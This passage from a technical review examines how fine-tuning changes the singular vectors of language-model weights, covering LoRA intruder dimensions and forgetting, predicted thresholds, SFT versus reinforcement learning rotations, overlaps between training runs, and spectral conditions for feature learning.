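Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa at several learning rates on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They measured forgetting as the model's loss on a sample of its pretraining text. Over all runs and epochs, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, compared with 0.59 in LLaMA2-7B. In neither model did the number of intruders correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task.

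However, a higher learning rate and longer training enlarge the update, which could increase both intruders and forgetting without one causing the other. Intruders also cannot explain the forgetting in full fine-tuning, which produced almost no intruders but usually forgot more than LoRA, even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task. LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates and when RoBERTa learned six tasks in sequence, with each task adding its own intruders.

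To test for a causal effect, they rescaled the strongest intruder in each matrix:

$$W_\lambda = W + (\lambda-1)\,s'_i\,u'_i v_i'^\top .$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing, and $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder. Each cell below gives the percentage change in test accuracy, followed by the percentage change in the forgetting that fine-tuning caused.

| Model, task and LoRA rank | $\lambda=0.7$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.3$ |
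|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, 8 | 0.0 / −33.2 | −0.6 / −45.0 | −1.6 / −50.6 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI, 1 | −0.6 / −11.0 | −2.7 / −13.7 | −8.3 / −14.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics, 16 | −2.7 / −28.2 | −6.6 / −40.4 | −15.0 / −46.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics, 256 | +0.5 / −15.5 | +1.8 / −25.2 | −0.1 / −33.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, code, 64 | +0.3 / −4.3 | −3.3 / −8.3 | −5.0 / −12.7 |

Shrinking an intruder modestly removed a good part of the forgetting with little loss of accuracy, but shrinking it further sometimes lowered accuracy more. Shuttleworth and colleagues write that halving an intruder lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by less than 2%, although their own results show a 2.7% loss for MNLI at rank 1. Scaling the intruder down to a tenth lowered accuracy by 18.7% for the same task and rank. Intruders therefore hold some of what LoRA learned, though often at a greater strength than the task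 needs.

For comparison, they scaled down a neighbouring singular vector that came from pretraining, and forgetting increased. This shows that weakening just any strong direction does not help. But shrinking an intruder moves the weights back towards $W_0$, while shrinking an old direction moves them further away, so the opposite effects are not very surprising. A better control would shrink the whole update, or a part of it that is not an intruder, by the same Frobenius norm. If that reduced forgetting less than shrinking the intruder did, then forgetting would depend on the intruder itself and not just on the size of the update.

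### Predicting when an intruder appears

How strong does an update have to be before it produces an intruder? For a random layer, the spike threshold depends only on the matrix's shape and the variance of its entries. A pretrained layer has a much less regular spectrum, so Xie and Alanwar put its measured singular values $s_i$ into the same theory. They choose a point $z_0$ slightly larger than the largest singular value and compute

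$$\varphi = \frac1p\sum_i \frac{z_0}{z_0^2-s_i^2},$$

where $p$ is the smaller dimension of the matrix. With $c$ for the smaller dimension divided by the larger, the critical strength $\theta$ then follows from

$$\frac{1}{\theta^2} = c\,\varphi^2 + (1-c)\,\frac{\varphi}{z_0}.$$ If the strongest singular value of the scaled update $(\alpha/r)BA$ is $t$, an intruder should appear once the update is multiplied by $\theta/t$. When this ratio is below 1, the adapter is already past the threshold as trained.

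The formula has no parameters fitted to data, but it requires a choice of $z_0$. As $z_0$ approaches the largest singular value, $\varphi$ grows without limit and the predicted threshold falls to zero. Xie and Alanwar varied $z_0$ from 0.01% to 3% above the largest singular value. In most of their models, this changed the typical layer's threshold by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4, slightly more than the factor of two they allow for a successful prediction.

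They tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven language models, including one without attention (Mamba) and one made of many small expert networks (OLMoE). For each matrix, they multiplied the update by each of 25 factors spanning a hundredfold range and recorded the first at which an intruder appeared among the top ten vectors, with $\epsilon = 0.5$. Before running these scans, they required at least 70% of predictions to fall within a factor of two of the measured value, and a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between the layers' predicted and measured thresholds.

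Across 9,840 such scans, 82% of the predictions were within a factor of two, and the rank correlation was 0.66. The formula also identified which layers had intruders at the trained strength, with a mean AUC of 0.89. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, it rates the first as closer to or further past its threshold 89% of the time on average. Nearly two thirds of the scans came from OLMoE, but the averages weight every adapter equally, so OLMoE does not dominate them.

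Simpler predictions do surprisingly well by the same measures:

| Prediction of the threshold | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and Alanwar's formula | 82% | 0.66 |
| Each adapter's median measured threshold | 83% | none |
| Largest singular value of $W_0$ | 71% | 0.72 |
| Average of two versions of the formula | 98% | 0.83 |

The median is as accurate as the formula because thresholds within one adapter are similar. But it can only be calculated after the scans, and it gives every layer the same value, so it cannot rank them. The largest-singular-value rule, which comes from an example by Shuttleworth and colleagues, ranks the layers slightly better than the formula does.

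The last row is the geometric mean of the main formula and a version that ignores isolated large singular values. Xie and Alanwar specified both versions in advance but decided to combine them after seeing the results. On six adapters trained by other people, which they had not used to make that decision, the combination was within a factor of two for 99.7% of layers.

In 22 of 24 adapters, real intruders appeared at lower strengths than the formula predicted, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. The formula assumes that the update's direction is random relative to $W_0$. Replacing that assumption with the update's measured overlaps with the old singular vectors raised the typical ratio of measured to predicted threshold from 0.80 to 0.90. Checking all the update's directions and taking the first to cross the threshold raised it to 0.95. An update can also reinforce or oppose the layer's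 own response to an input, which strongly shifts the threshold in a simple random layer. In these adapters, the sign of that effect was random, and including it made the predictions worse.

### Why full fine-tuning rarely produces intruders

At their trained strength, the rank-256 adapters had intruders in 91% of Mistral's matrices, 45% of Mamba's, 8–17% of Qwen's and Llama's, and none of OLMo-2's. LoRA does not always produce intruders, even with the same training recipe.

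Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on the same data for the same number of steps. The updates were spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. Outside the leading pretrained directions, the strongest component typically reached less than 1% of the critical strength. Full fine-tuning can therefore change the weights a great deal without any one new direction being strong enough to stand out, which explains the contrast that Shuttleworth and colleagues observed, at least for these two models.

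Whether a concentrated update produces intruders also depends on its direction. They tested this by adding artificial updates of equal Frobenius norm to about 24 Qwen matrices. Updates concentrated in one random direction produced intruders in every matrix at the predicted strength. Updates along the leading old vectors produced none at any strength. Updates along old vectors from the bulk created a spectral outlier but never an intruder, because the amplified direction was already a singular vector. When they spread the same norm over 16 random directions, intruders appeared only at three times the strength.

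### Equal-sized updates in different layers

Xie and Alanwar came closer to controlling for the size of the weight change. They strengthened an adapter only in layers predicted to be above the threshold in one condition, and only in layers predicted to be below it in the other, adding the same total Frobenius norm each time. In Mistral, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first condition but only to 39 in the second.

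The difference was much smaller for Qwen, whose perplexity rose by 4.2 and 2.7 respectively, and for Llama, where the ratio was about 1.5. These results suggest that the size of an update is not all that matters. However, the two conditions changed different layers, and some layers may be more sensitive than others for reasons unrelated to intruders. Scaling two parts of the update within the same layer would avoid that problem.

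Calculating a threshold for every layer also brought little practical benefit. Limiting each layer's update according to its threshold reduced Mistral's forgetting by 62%, from 4.71 to 1.77 points of perplexity, but reducing all layers' updates uniformly, with the same average strength, worked equally well within the noise. Training with half the learning rate lowered forgetting further, to 1.12 points, and gave slightly higher accuracy on mathematics problems than the original adapter.

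### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *The Path Not Taken* by measuring the principal angles between the top-$k$ singular subspaces before and after training. They used full fine-tuning, and their reinforcement learning used rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

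One comparison followed an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Another used two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained by each method, with similar mathematics scores. In both, supervised fine-tuning rotated the leading subspaces much more than reinforcement learning did. It also changed the singular values more, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

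Zhu and colleagues explain this with three mechanisms. Reinforcement learning allows only a small change in the model's output probabilities at each step, which limits how much the weights change. The structure of the pretrained weights then steers the change away from their leading directions. Finally, the weights are stored in a 16-bit number format that rounds away very small changes, so many weights appear untouched.

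The first mechanism could produce the smaller angles on its own. Their argument relies on Wedin's theorem, which allows less rotation for a smaller update, whatever method produced it. The two methods also seem to have made updates of very different sizes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 69.5% for the reinforcement learning that followed. In the two versions of the larger model, the figures were 18.8% and 68.3%.

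To show that reinforcement learning avoids the leading singular directions, one would have to compare the rotation it causes with the rotation from a random update of the same norm, or from a supervised update scaled down to that norm. Zhu and colleagues found equally small rotations in models trained by DPO and SimPO. These methods learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so an argument that relies on training with the model's own fresh answers does not directly apply to them. A small update would explain the small rotations in all of these cases.

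Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They call a weight principal if it is among the largest entries of a low-rank approximation to $W_0$, and they found that reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict. Rounding could explain some of this. A stored weight changes only if the update exceeds about 0.2–0.4% of its value, so the same small update can change a small weight but not a large one. When they excluded principal weights that were themselves small, the rest changed even less often, which rounding would also cause.

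In another test, they rotated the internal coordinates of two layers in a way that left the model's function exactly the same. Reinforcement learning then changed different weight positions in those layers, and the match with an earlier run fell to chance. Zhu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. But with plain gradient descent, rotating the coordinates would simply rotate the update with them, so the positions would change even if the update had the same effect on the model. This experiment measured where the weights changed, not how the model behaved. The overlap matrix between $W_0$ and $W$ doesn't have this problem, because a rotation applied to both matrices leaves it unchanged. (Two separately trained networks need not share coordinates in this way.)

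### Principal angles that match chance

Jin and colleagues reached a different result in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, a draft that still contains to-do notes. They found supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rotated the singular vectors by almost the same amounts. For both methods, the reported principal angles run from 25–30° up to 90°. Comparing two complete bases cannot produce such angles.

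The first up-projection matrix of Llama-3.2-11B has 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, so only its right singular vectors form a complete basis. The 4,096 left singular vectors from the thin SVD span only part of the output space, so angles between two such subspaces can be informative.

We can calculate what those angles would be if the two subspaces had nothing to do with each other. For two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a large $n$-dimensional space, with $c = k/n$ at most one half, the principal angles range from $\theta_{\min}$ to 90°, where

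$$\cos^2\theta_{\min} = 4c(1-c).$$

Here $c$ is 4,096/14,336, or 2/7, so the smallest angle is 25°. The key and value matrices have 1,024 outputs and 4,096 inputs, so their right singular vectors would give angles of at least 30°. Jin and colleagues report that these matrices follow the same trend.

The published angles are therefore what one would expect from unrelated matrices, but a fine-tuned model should be far closer to its base model. For all the angles to be at least 25°, the update's Frobenius norm would have to be more than 40% of the fine-tuned matrix's, which is hard to believe with a learning rate of one millionth. A calculation error, such as comparing bases from matrices that do not correspond, seems more likely. It would also explain why the curves for the two methods coincide.

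Principal angles are sorted from smallest to largest, so a curve of them always rises. The rise in Jin and colleagues' curve is therefore not evidence for their conclusion that training preserves the leading directions and redefines the weaker ones.

### Forgetting and recovery in a card game

The same draft tested models on a card game in which they must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) later extended the work to a navigation task, matrix problems and a broader set of public tests. In both papers, out-of-distribution performance peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then fell, while performance on the trained task kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered some or most of the lost performance.

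| Model and test | Best supervised checkpoint | End of supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, card game | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, card game | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, average of six public tests | 55.3% | 51.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, average of six public tests | 46.4% | 42.0% | 43.6% |

The Qwen result on the card game is weak evidence. All the card-game percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 234, so the test probably had 234 hands, and Qwen's score fell and then recovered by only six hands. Choosing the best supervised checkpoint by its test score also makes the later decline look somewhat larger than it was. Llama's drop is harder to attribute to chance, and the public tests support the same general pattern.

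The later paper also shows that recovery depends on when reinforcement learning begins. For Llama on the card game, reinforcement learning helped only when it started between supervised checkpoints 420 and 1,200. When it started from earlier checkpoints, the model received too few rewards to learn from, and from later ones it received them too often for them to be a useful signal. Even when reinforcement learning helped, the resulting model rarely beat the best early checkpoint.

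In both papers the singular values stayed almost constant, and Jin and colleagues link the forgetting and recovery to rotations of the singular vectors. But when singular values are closely spaced, noise also rotates the vectors while barely changing the values. In a 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrix, noise with 10% of the initial norm thoroughly mixes neighbouring vectors but raises the singular values by only 0.5%. We therefore can't tell from stable singular values and rotated vectors whether the model learned, forgot or just accumulated noise.

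The draft also gives a mathematical argument for why training would tend to produce rotations. Two consecutive matrices can rotate in opposite ways and leave their product unchanged, while barely increasing the size of the weights. But if the product stays the same, so does the model's output, so such a rotation cannot cause forgetting. Plain gradient descent also would not move in that direction, because the loss does not change along it.

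### Putting the old singular vectors back

The intervention in the draft by Jin and colleagues provides more direct evidence. After supervised fine-tuning, they replaced the new singular vectors in some layers with the pretrained ones and kept the new singular values:

$$W_{\text{restored}} = U_0\,S'\,V_0^\top .$$

Restoring the vectors with the largest 20% of singular values, or all the vectors in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70–80% of the performance on the changed card game. Restoring the vectors in the middle layers lowered performance on the original game the most. Jin and colleagues conclude that the directions of the singular vectors matter much more than the singular values.

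But fine-tuning had changed the singular values by at most about 0.005. If $S'$ is almost equal to $S_0$, then $W_{\text{restored}}$ is almost equal to $W_0$, so restoring all the vectors in a layer undoes nearly all of that layer's fine-tuning. The experiment shows that changes in some layers hurt performance on the altered game, but it cannot separate the effect of rotating the singular vectors from the effect of the whole update.

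They also took the model trained further with reinforcement learning and replaced its singular vectors with those from supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy on the changed game fell from 16.2% to 10.6% for Llama and from 19.8% to 19.0% for Qwen. If the singular values again differ very little, the swap mostly restores the earlier weights, so accuracy should move back towards the earlier score.

A fairer test would separately undo two parts of the same update with equal Frobenius norms, one in the leading singular directions and one in the bulk, and compare the recovery. Measuring the singular vectors' overlap with the original model before and after reinforcement learning would also show whether it rotates them back. Zhu and colleagues found small rotations after reinforcement learning, so a large reversal is unlikely in their models, though they studied different tasks.

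### Restricting where training can act

Zhu and colleagues restricted which weights reinforcement learning could change in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. After 500 training steps, they measured the model's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Weights that could change | Share of weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 58.6% |
| Principal weights | 50% | 55.4% |
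| Non-principal weights | 50% | 56.9% |
| Non-principal or small weights | 74% | 58.4% |
| Random selection | 74% | 56.9% |

Training only the non-principal weights worked better than training the same number of principal ones, and the selection in the fourth row worked better than a random one of equal size. This supports the view that reinforcement learning makes less use of principal weights. But the differences are only 1.5 percentage points, and each figure comes from a single training run. The experiment also selected individual weights, and changing one can alter many singular vectors at once.

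A second experiment controlled the singular directions more directly by using PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts its two thin matrices from the leading singular vectors of $W_0$. In reinforcement learning, PiSSA gave no clear improvement over ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed earlier. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the forced movement along the leading directions. But PiSSA's matrices also start with much larger entries than LoRA's, where $B$ is zero, so the same learning rate can change the layer more. Matching the size of the updates would show whether their direction was responsible.

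In the later of their two papers, Jin and colleagues propose keeping each supervised fine-tuning update perpendicular to the leading singular directions that they associate with performance under changed conditions. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen directions would be a useful control, because any such constraint also shrinks the update, which could by itself reduce forgetting.

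## What can overlaps between two separate training runs show?

If two networks start from different random weights, train on the same data and end with a singular vector in common, the starting weights cannot explain the match. The direction probably reflects the data, or the architecture and training method that the runs share. Researchers therefore treat recurring directions as candidates for structure learned from the data. Repeating the comparison across datasets helps to separate directions specific to one dataset from those that almost any training would produce.

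Two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model are a weaker test because their shared $W_0$ can push both updates in similar directions whatever the data. But a shared start makes the runs easier to compare, since each hidden neuron begins as the same neuron in both. When networks have different random starts, the numbering of their hidden neurons is arbitrary, so the overlaps can miss a match between two networks that are identical except for neuron order.

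### Reordering the neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer, $W_2 f(W_1x)$, and a permutation matrix $P$ that reorders the hidden neurons. Replacing $W_1$ by $PW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^\top$ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because $f$ acts on each neuron separately and $P^\top$ undoes the reordering. The first matrix becomes

$$PW_1 = (PU)\,S\,V^\top,$$

so its singular values and right singular vectors stay the same, but the entries of its left singular vectors change places. In $W_2$, the right vectors change and the left ones stay the same. A matrix between two hidden layers can change on both sides.

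Randomly reordering the neurons in a layer of 1,000 typically reduces a left singular vector's overlap with itself from 1 to about 0.001, which is the chance level. The reordered network still computes the same function as the original, so low overlaps between the hidden layers of independently trained networks are not evidence that the networks learned different things.

The only hidden direction that independent runs can easily share is the constant vector, whose entries are all equal. If the initial weights are independent random numbers, every numbering of the hidden neurons is equally likely. Averaged over many runs, a fixed direction's overlap with a new run's singular vector can then exceed chance only if the direction lies partly along the constant vector, which no reordering changes. Positive ReLU activations also favour this vector, so it is among the least informative hidden directions.

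A researcher can try to match the neurons first, for example by how similarly they respond to a set of inputs, and then reorder one of the matrices. The matching must not use the singular vectors themselves, because that can create overlap between unrelated vectors. For example, sorting the entries of two unrelated random vectors of length 1,000 raises their cosine above 0.99. Matching by responses can also inflate the overlap, since it picks the best of many candidates, so the control runs need the same matching.

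The right singular vectors of an image network's first layer can be compared directly between runs because they are in the space of input pixels, and pixel 17 is the same pixel in every run. This isn't true of the first block of a language model, because its inputs are learned token embeddings, whose coordinates can be reordered in the same way throughout the network without affecting the output.

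A low overlap can be misleading even in the first layer, where both runs share an input space. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 also leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling can turn a layer with weights $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ into $\mathrm{diag}(2,3)$, which makes the singular vectors swap places, as in the earlier example. Runs with the same initial scale and training settings should rarely differ this much.

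### Does reordering matter within one run?

Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, use reordering to argue against cosine similarity as a measure of forgetting. Their paper proposes a fine-tuning method that only rescales the inputs to each frozen layer. They object to Shuttleworth and colleagues' definition of intruder dimensions because a model with reordered neurons has forgotten nothing, yet its singular vectors have lower cosines with the old ones. Their example is

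$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad PW_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

No left singular vector of the first matrix has an absolute cosine above 0.74 with any of the second.

The example is correct, but fine-tuning does not normally reorder neurons. It changes the weights in small steps, and gradient descent has no tendency to swap two neurons along with their matching weights in the next layer. Randomly reordering all the neurons of a wide Gaussian layer would change the layer by about 141% of its Frobenius norm and reduce the cosine between the old and new weights to about 0. In the seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Altaf measured, the norm of the updates was only 1–13% of the norm of the weights, and the cosine was at least 0.99.

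A small update can still include a few swapped neurons, since swapping two neurons in a 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian layer changes it by only 6%. The argument is also less certain after long further training. For three models specialised in code or mathematics, Altaf found updates of 89–156% and cosines of 0.20–0.60. One could check such a model by comparing each neuron's weights with those of all the neurons before the further training. If the neurons had changed places, many would match an old neuron in a different position better than the one in their own.

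Wang and colleagues propose a definition of intruders based on subspaces, which they describe as unaffected by reordering. They define $S_0$ as the span of the leading left singular vectors of $W_0$, using just enough vectors to account for a chosen share of the sum of its squared singular values. A unit vector in the span of the fine-tuned matrix's left singular vectors with non-zero singular values is an intruder if the squared length of its projection onto $S_0$ is below a threshold.

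Their own 2 × 2 example shows that this measure also changes when neurons are reordered. The first singular value holds 99.6% of the squared sum, so with a required share of 99%, $S_0$ is the line through $(0.40, 0.91)$. Reordering the neurons of the second matrix alone turns its leading left vector into $(0.91, 0.40)$. The vector's squared projection onto $S_0$ then falls from 1 to 0.55, the square of the cosine between the two leading vectors (0.74). Reordering both matrices in the same way changes neither the projection nor the cosines.

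The main advantage of using a subspace is that mixing among the vectors inside it does not affect the result. However, if $S_0$ leaves out any singular vector of $W_0$ with a non-zero singular value, the definition counts that vector as an intruder even when fine-tuning has changed nothing, because the vector is perpendicular to $S_0$. Testing only the leading singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix would avoid the worst of this problem.

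### Fine-tuning runs from the same weights

Because the labels persist, we can compare the left singular vectors of updates that start from the same model. Altaf did this for the instruction, Wikipedia and code runs described earlier. For each attention and feed-forward matrix, he computed the subspace overlap between the top 16 left singular vectors of two updates, then averaged over the model.

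| Updates compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Code, shorter and longer run | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and shuffled words | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Instructions and shuffled words | 0.17 | 0.10 |
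| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The kind of data clearly influences the directions. On SmolLM2, two runs on the same kind of data overlapped about three to four times as much as two runs on different kinds. Stable rank differed much less between these updates, so overlaps can reveal an effect of the data that rank measures largely miss. The right singular vectors gave the same ordering, with even smaller overlaps between different kinds of data.

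Changing the kind of data reduces the overlap less on Qwen than on SmolLM2. With the chance level subtracted, about two thirds of the average overlap between seeds remains on Qwen, compared with about a quarter on SmolLM2. Much of what two Qwen updates share therefore does not depend on the kind of text. The shuffled-text run supports this. A model can learn little from shuffled text beyond word frequencies, yet the resulting update overlaps with the instruction update almost as much as the code update does. The common part could come from $W_0$, from the optimiser or from very general properties of text. We cannot distinguish these sources here because every run starts from the same weights.

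Shared vocabulary explains some of the overlap between datasets. On SmolLM2, a run trained on Wikipedia text overlaps more with a run trained on the same text with its words shuffled (0.18) than with a run trained on code (0.12). On Qwen the difference is only 0.01, too small to interpret from one pair of runs.

An overlap of 0.32 between seeds is well above chance but far from complete agreement. The second run also used a different data sample, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from the new examples and how much from their order. Running the same examples in a new order would measure the effect of order alone.

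Training length also affects overlap. The two code runs took about 700 optimiser steps each, compared with about 1,840 for instruction tuning, so their lower overlap may have little to do with the code data. Altaf also trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, using about 2.6 times as many tokens as in each short code run. This longer run overlapped more with the original code run than the second short run did.

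One explanation is that longer training averages out noise. Suppose each run gives a noisy estimate of one common subspace. The overlap between two runs is then roughly the product of their overlaps with that subspace. On Qwen, each short run would overlap with the common subspace by 0.51, and the long run by 0.73. Two long runs with different seeds should then overlap by about 0.53 on Qwen and 0.86 on SmolLM2. Further runs could test this. But if the longer run reused files from the original run, the shared examples would also raise the overlap between those two runs.

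Altaf's preference experiment shows that two updates can share directions even if the model learned no preference in one of the runs. On Qwen, two DPO runs with different seeds and data samples overlapped by 0.28. A control run with randomly swapped answers overlapped with the first run by 0.27. Altaf concludes that almost none of the update's direction came from learning the preferences.

The comparison slightly favours the control, because it used the same answer pairs as the first run. Sharing those pairs could have raised the overlap by about as much as losing the preferences lowered it, and a swapped control on new pairs would show whether it did. Overlaps also don't depend on the sign of an update. At the start of DPO, swapping a pair of answers exactly reverses its gradient but leaves the singular directions the same. A high overlap therefore cannot show whether two runs pushed the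 model towards the same answers.

### First layers from different random weights

Park and colleagues made the stricter comparison between runs with different initial weights. They begin with a single linear layer that learns to imitate a teacher matrix of rank one, $W^*=uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors. There is no hidden layer, so the neurons cannot change places. With unlimited Gaussian data and step size $\varepsilon$, the weights after $t$ steps are

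$$W_t = (1-\varepsilon)^t\,W_0 + \left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]uv^\top.$$

For $\varepsilon<1$, the random part shrinks while the spike grows. If the layer has $r$ times as many outputs as inputs and the initial entries have variance $\sigma_W^2$ divided by the number of inputs, a singular value leaves the bulk after

$$t_c = \frac{\ln(1+r^{1/4}\sigma_W)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

steps. With $r=0.5$ and $\sigma_W=1$, this takes about 6 steps at a step size of 0.1 and about 61 at 0.01. After that, the top singular vectors of all runs tilt towards the same $u$ and $v$, whatever their initial weights. Larger initial weights delay this. A step size between 1 and 2 makes the weights oscillate around the solution, and one above 2 makes them diverge.

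For real data, they trained the age-estimation networks described earlier for 300 epochs, with a range of step sizes and initial weights, and compared the first layers between seeds. They report subspace overlap for these networks but the absolute cosine for the linear model, so the values for a single direction are not directly comparable.

| Region | Settings | Subspace overlap between seeds |
|---|---|---|
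| Ferromagnetic | intermediate values | well above chance over a wide range of $k$ |
| Disordered | small steps, large initial weights | about $k/n$ for every $k$ |
| Paramagnetic | large steps, small initial weights | high for the first direction only |
| Mixed | large steps, large initial weights | between disordered and paramagnetic |

The networks predicted ages best in the ferromagnetic region, where the shared subspace emerged during training. The subspace's leading vectors, shown as images, resembled facial features and differed from the principal components of the photographs. In the disordered region, the leading vectors looked like noise. In the linear model, small steps only delay the emergence of the shared direction, so some disordered networks might have developed one with longer training.

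In the paramagnetic region, the shared direction was the photographs' main pattern of variation, the global property described earlier. The top singular vectors therefore agreed between seeds in this region as well as in the ferromagnetic region. The overlap at larger $k$ separates the two regions in these experiments, but it might not for a dataset with several strong principal components, because every run could pick up all of them without learning the task.

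Park and colleagues suggest that overlaps between seeds could reveal poor training settings without a test set. This would require at least two training runs and a comparison of the shared subspace with the principal components of the inputs, since a high overlap for one direction is not enough.

Even when the shared subspace differs from the principal components, the overlap may have a simple explanation, because uncentred photographs bias every run's updates towards the average face. Training with several random seeds after shuffling the ages among the photographs would show how much of the overlap depends on the link between faces and ages.

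## Can overlaps tell whether a layer has learned features?

Overlaps alone cannot show whether a layer has learned features, because feature learning depends on how far the layer's activations move. How far the singular vectors turn depends on the size of the update relative to the gaps between singular values, and those gaps shrink as the layer gets wider. Training can therefore erase the overlap matrix's diagonal throughout the bulk of the spectrum while hardly changing the activations. A layer can also learn features while every overlap stays at its initial value.

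### How large an update has to be

Yang and colleagues define feature learning by the size of the activations and their changes, and they derive from this a condition on the weights. For a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, their spectral condition is

$$\lVert W\rVert = \Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}\right), \qquad \lVert \Delta W\rVert = \Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}\right),$$

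where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the spectral norm and $\Theta(x)$ means a quantity that stays within constant factors of $x$ as the width grows. In a square layer, both norms must therefore stay roughly constant.

The activations entering the layer have length of order $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$, and those leaving it should have length of order $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$. A matrix cannot stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, so the condition stops the activations from growing too large. The condition must also stop them from changing too little, which requires the incoming activations to lie along directions that the matrix stretches strongly. A Gaussian matrix with at least as many outputs as inputs stretches a typical vector by at least half its spectral norm. A gradient update from one example stretches the incoming activation vector by the update's full spectral norm, because that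 vector is the update's right singular vector.

With larger batches, Yang and colleagues have to assume that the contributions of different examples do not cancel. They checked this on randomly initialised networks 300 units wide, using CIFAR-10 images. The stable rank of an update stayed below 10 even for large batches, and the update remained well aligned with the incoming activations.

Yang and colleagues then trained networks between 16 and 4,096 units wide on 200 images of aeroplanes and cars, using two rules for setting the initial weights and learning rates. Under the maximal update parametrization (μP), which satisfies the spectral condition, the relative changes in the activations and in the spectral norm of the weights stayed roughly constant with width. Under the neural tangent parametrization, which leads to lazy training at large width, both changes fell as $1/\sqrt n$, where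 $n$ is the width, or by a factor of 16 from the narrowest network to the widest. They call the Frobenius norm deceptive because its relative change can shrink with width even when the change in spectral norm does not.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the first layer satisfies it and training doesn't change the weights of any later layers, their activations still change because their inputs do.

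### When standard training meets the condition

Most networks use standard parametrization, in which the variance of each layer's initial weights is inversely proportional to its number of inputs and every layer has the same learning rate. The usual theory predicts that such a network, when its width $n$ is large, is stable only if the learning rate falls at least as fast as $1/n$, and that the change in its features during training then shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) describes this failure to learn features specifically for mean squared error, a loss that averages the squared difference between output and target.

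Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, behaves differently. Suppose plain gradient descent uses a learning rate proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.

| Learning rate | Mean squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha \ge 1$ | stable, feature changes vanish | stable, feature changes vanish |
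| $\tfrac12 < \alpha < 1$ | diverges | stable, changes in hidden layers shrink as $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ |
| $\alpha = \tfrac12$ | diverges | stable, changes in hidden layers do not shrink |
| $\alpha < \tfrac12$ | diverges | diverges |

In the two middle rows, the network's raw class scores grow without limit with width. Cross-entropy converts the scores into probabilities, so the gradients remain bounded, but with mean squared error the gradients grow with the scores and training breaks down. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the hidden layers after the first meet the condition on $\Delta W$, but the first layer's features still change less and less as the width increases.

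Haas and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks up to 16,384 units wide and on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Under cross-entropy with plain gradient descent, the largest stable learning rate closely followed $n^{-1/2}$. They also tracked the alignment between a language model's updates and the incoming activations over about 2,000 batches. The alignment weakened during training but depended very little on width.

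Liu and Gu (2026), in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, repeat the older, more general claim that standard parametrization forces wide networks into lazy training. They study language models that use a recurrent memory matrix instead of ordinary attention. In their experiments, the best learning rate for a narrow model carried over to wider ones under their version of μP, but not under standard parametrization. This is a good practical reason to prefer μP, but it is not evidence that features stopped changing under standard parametrization.

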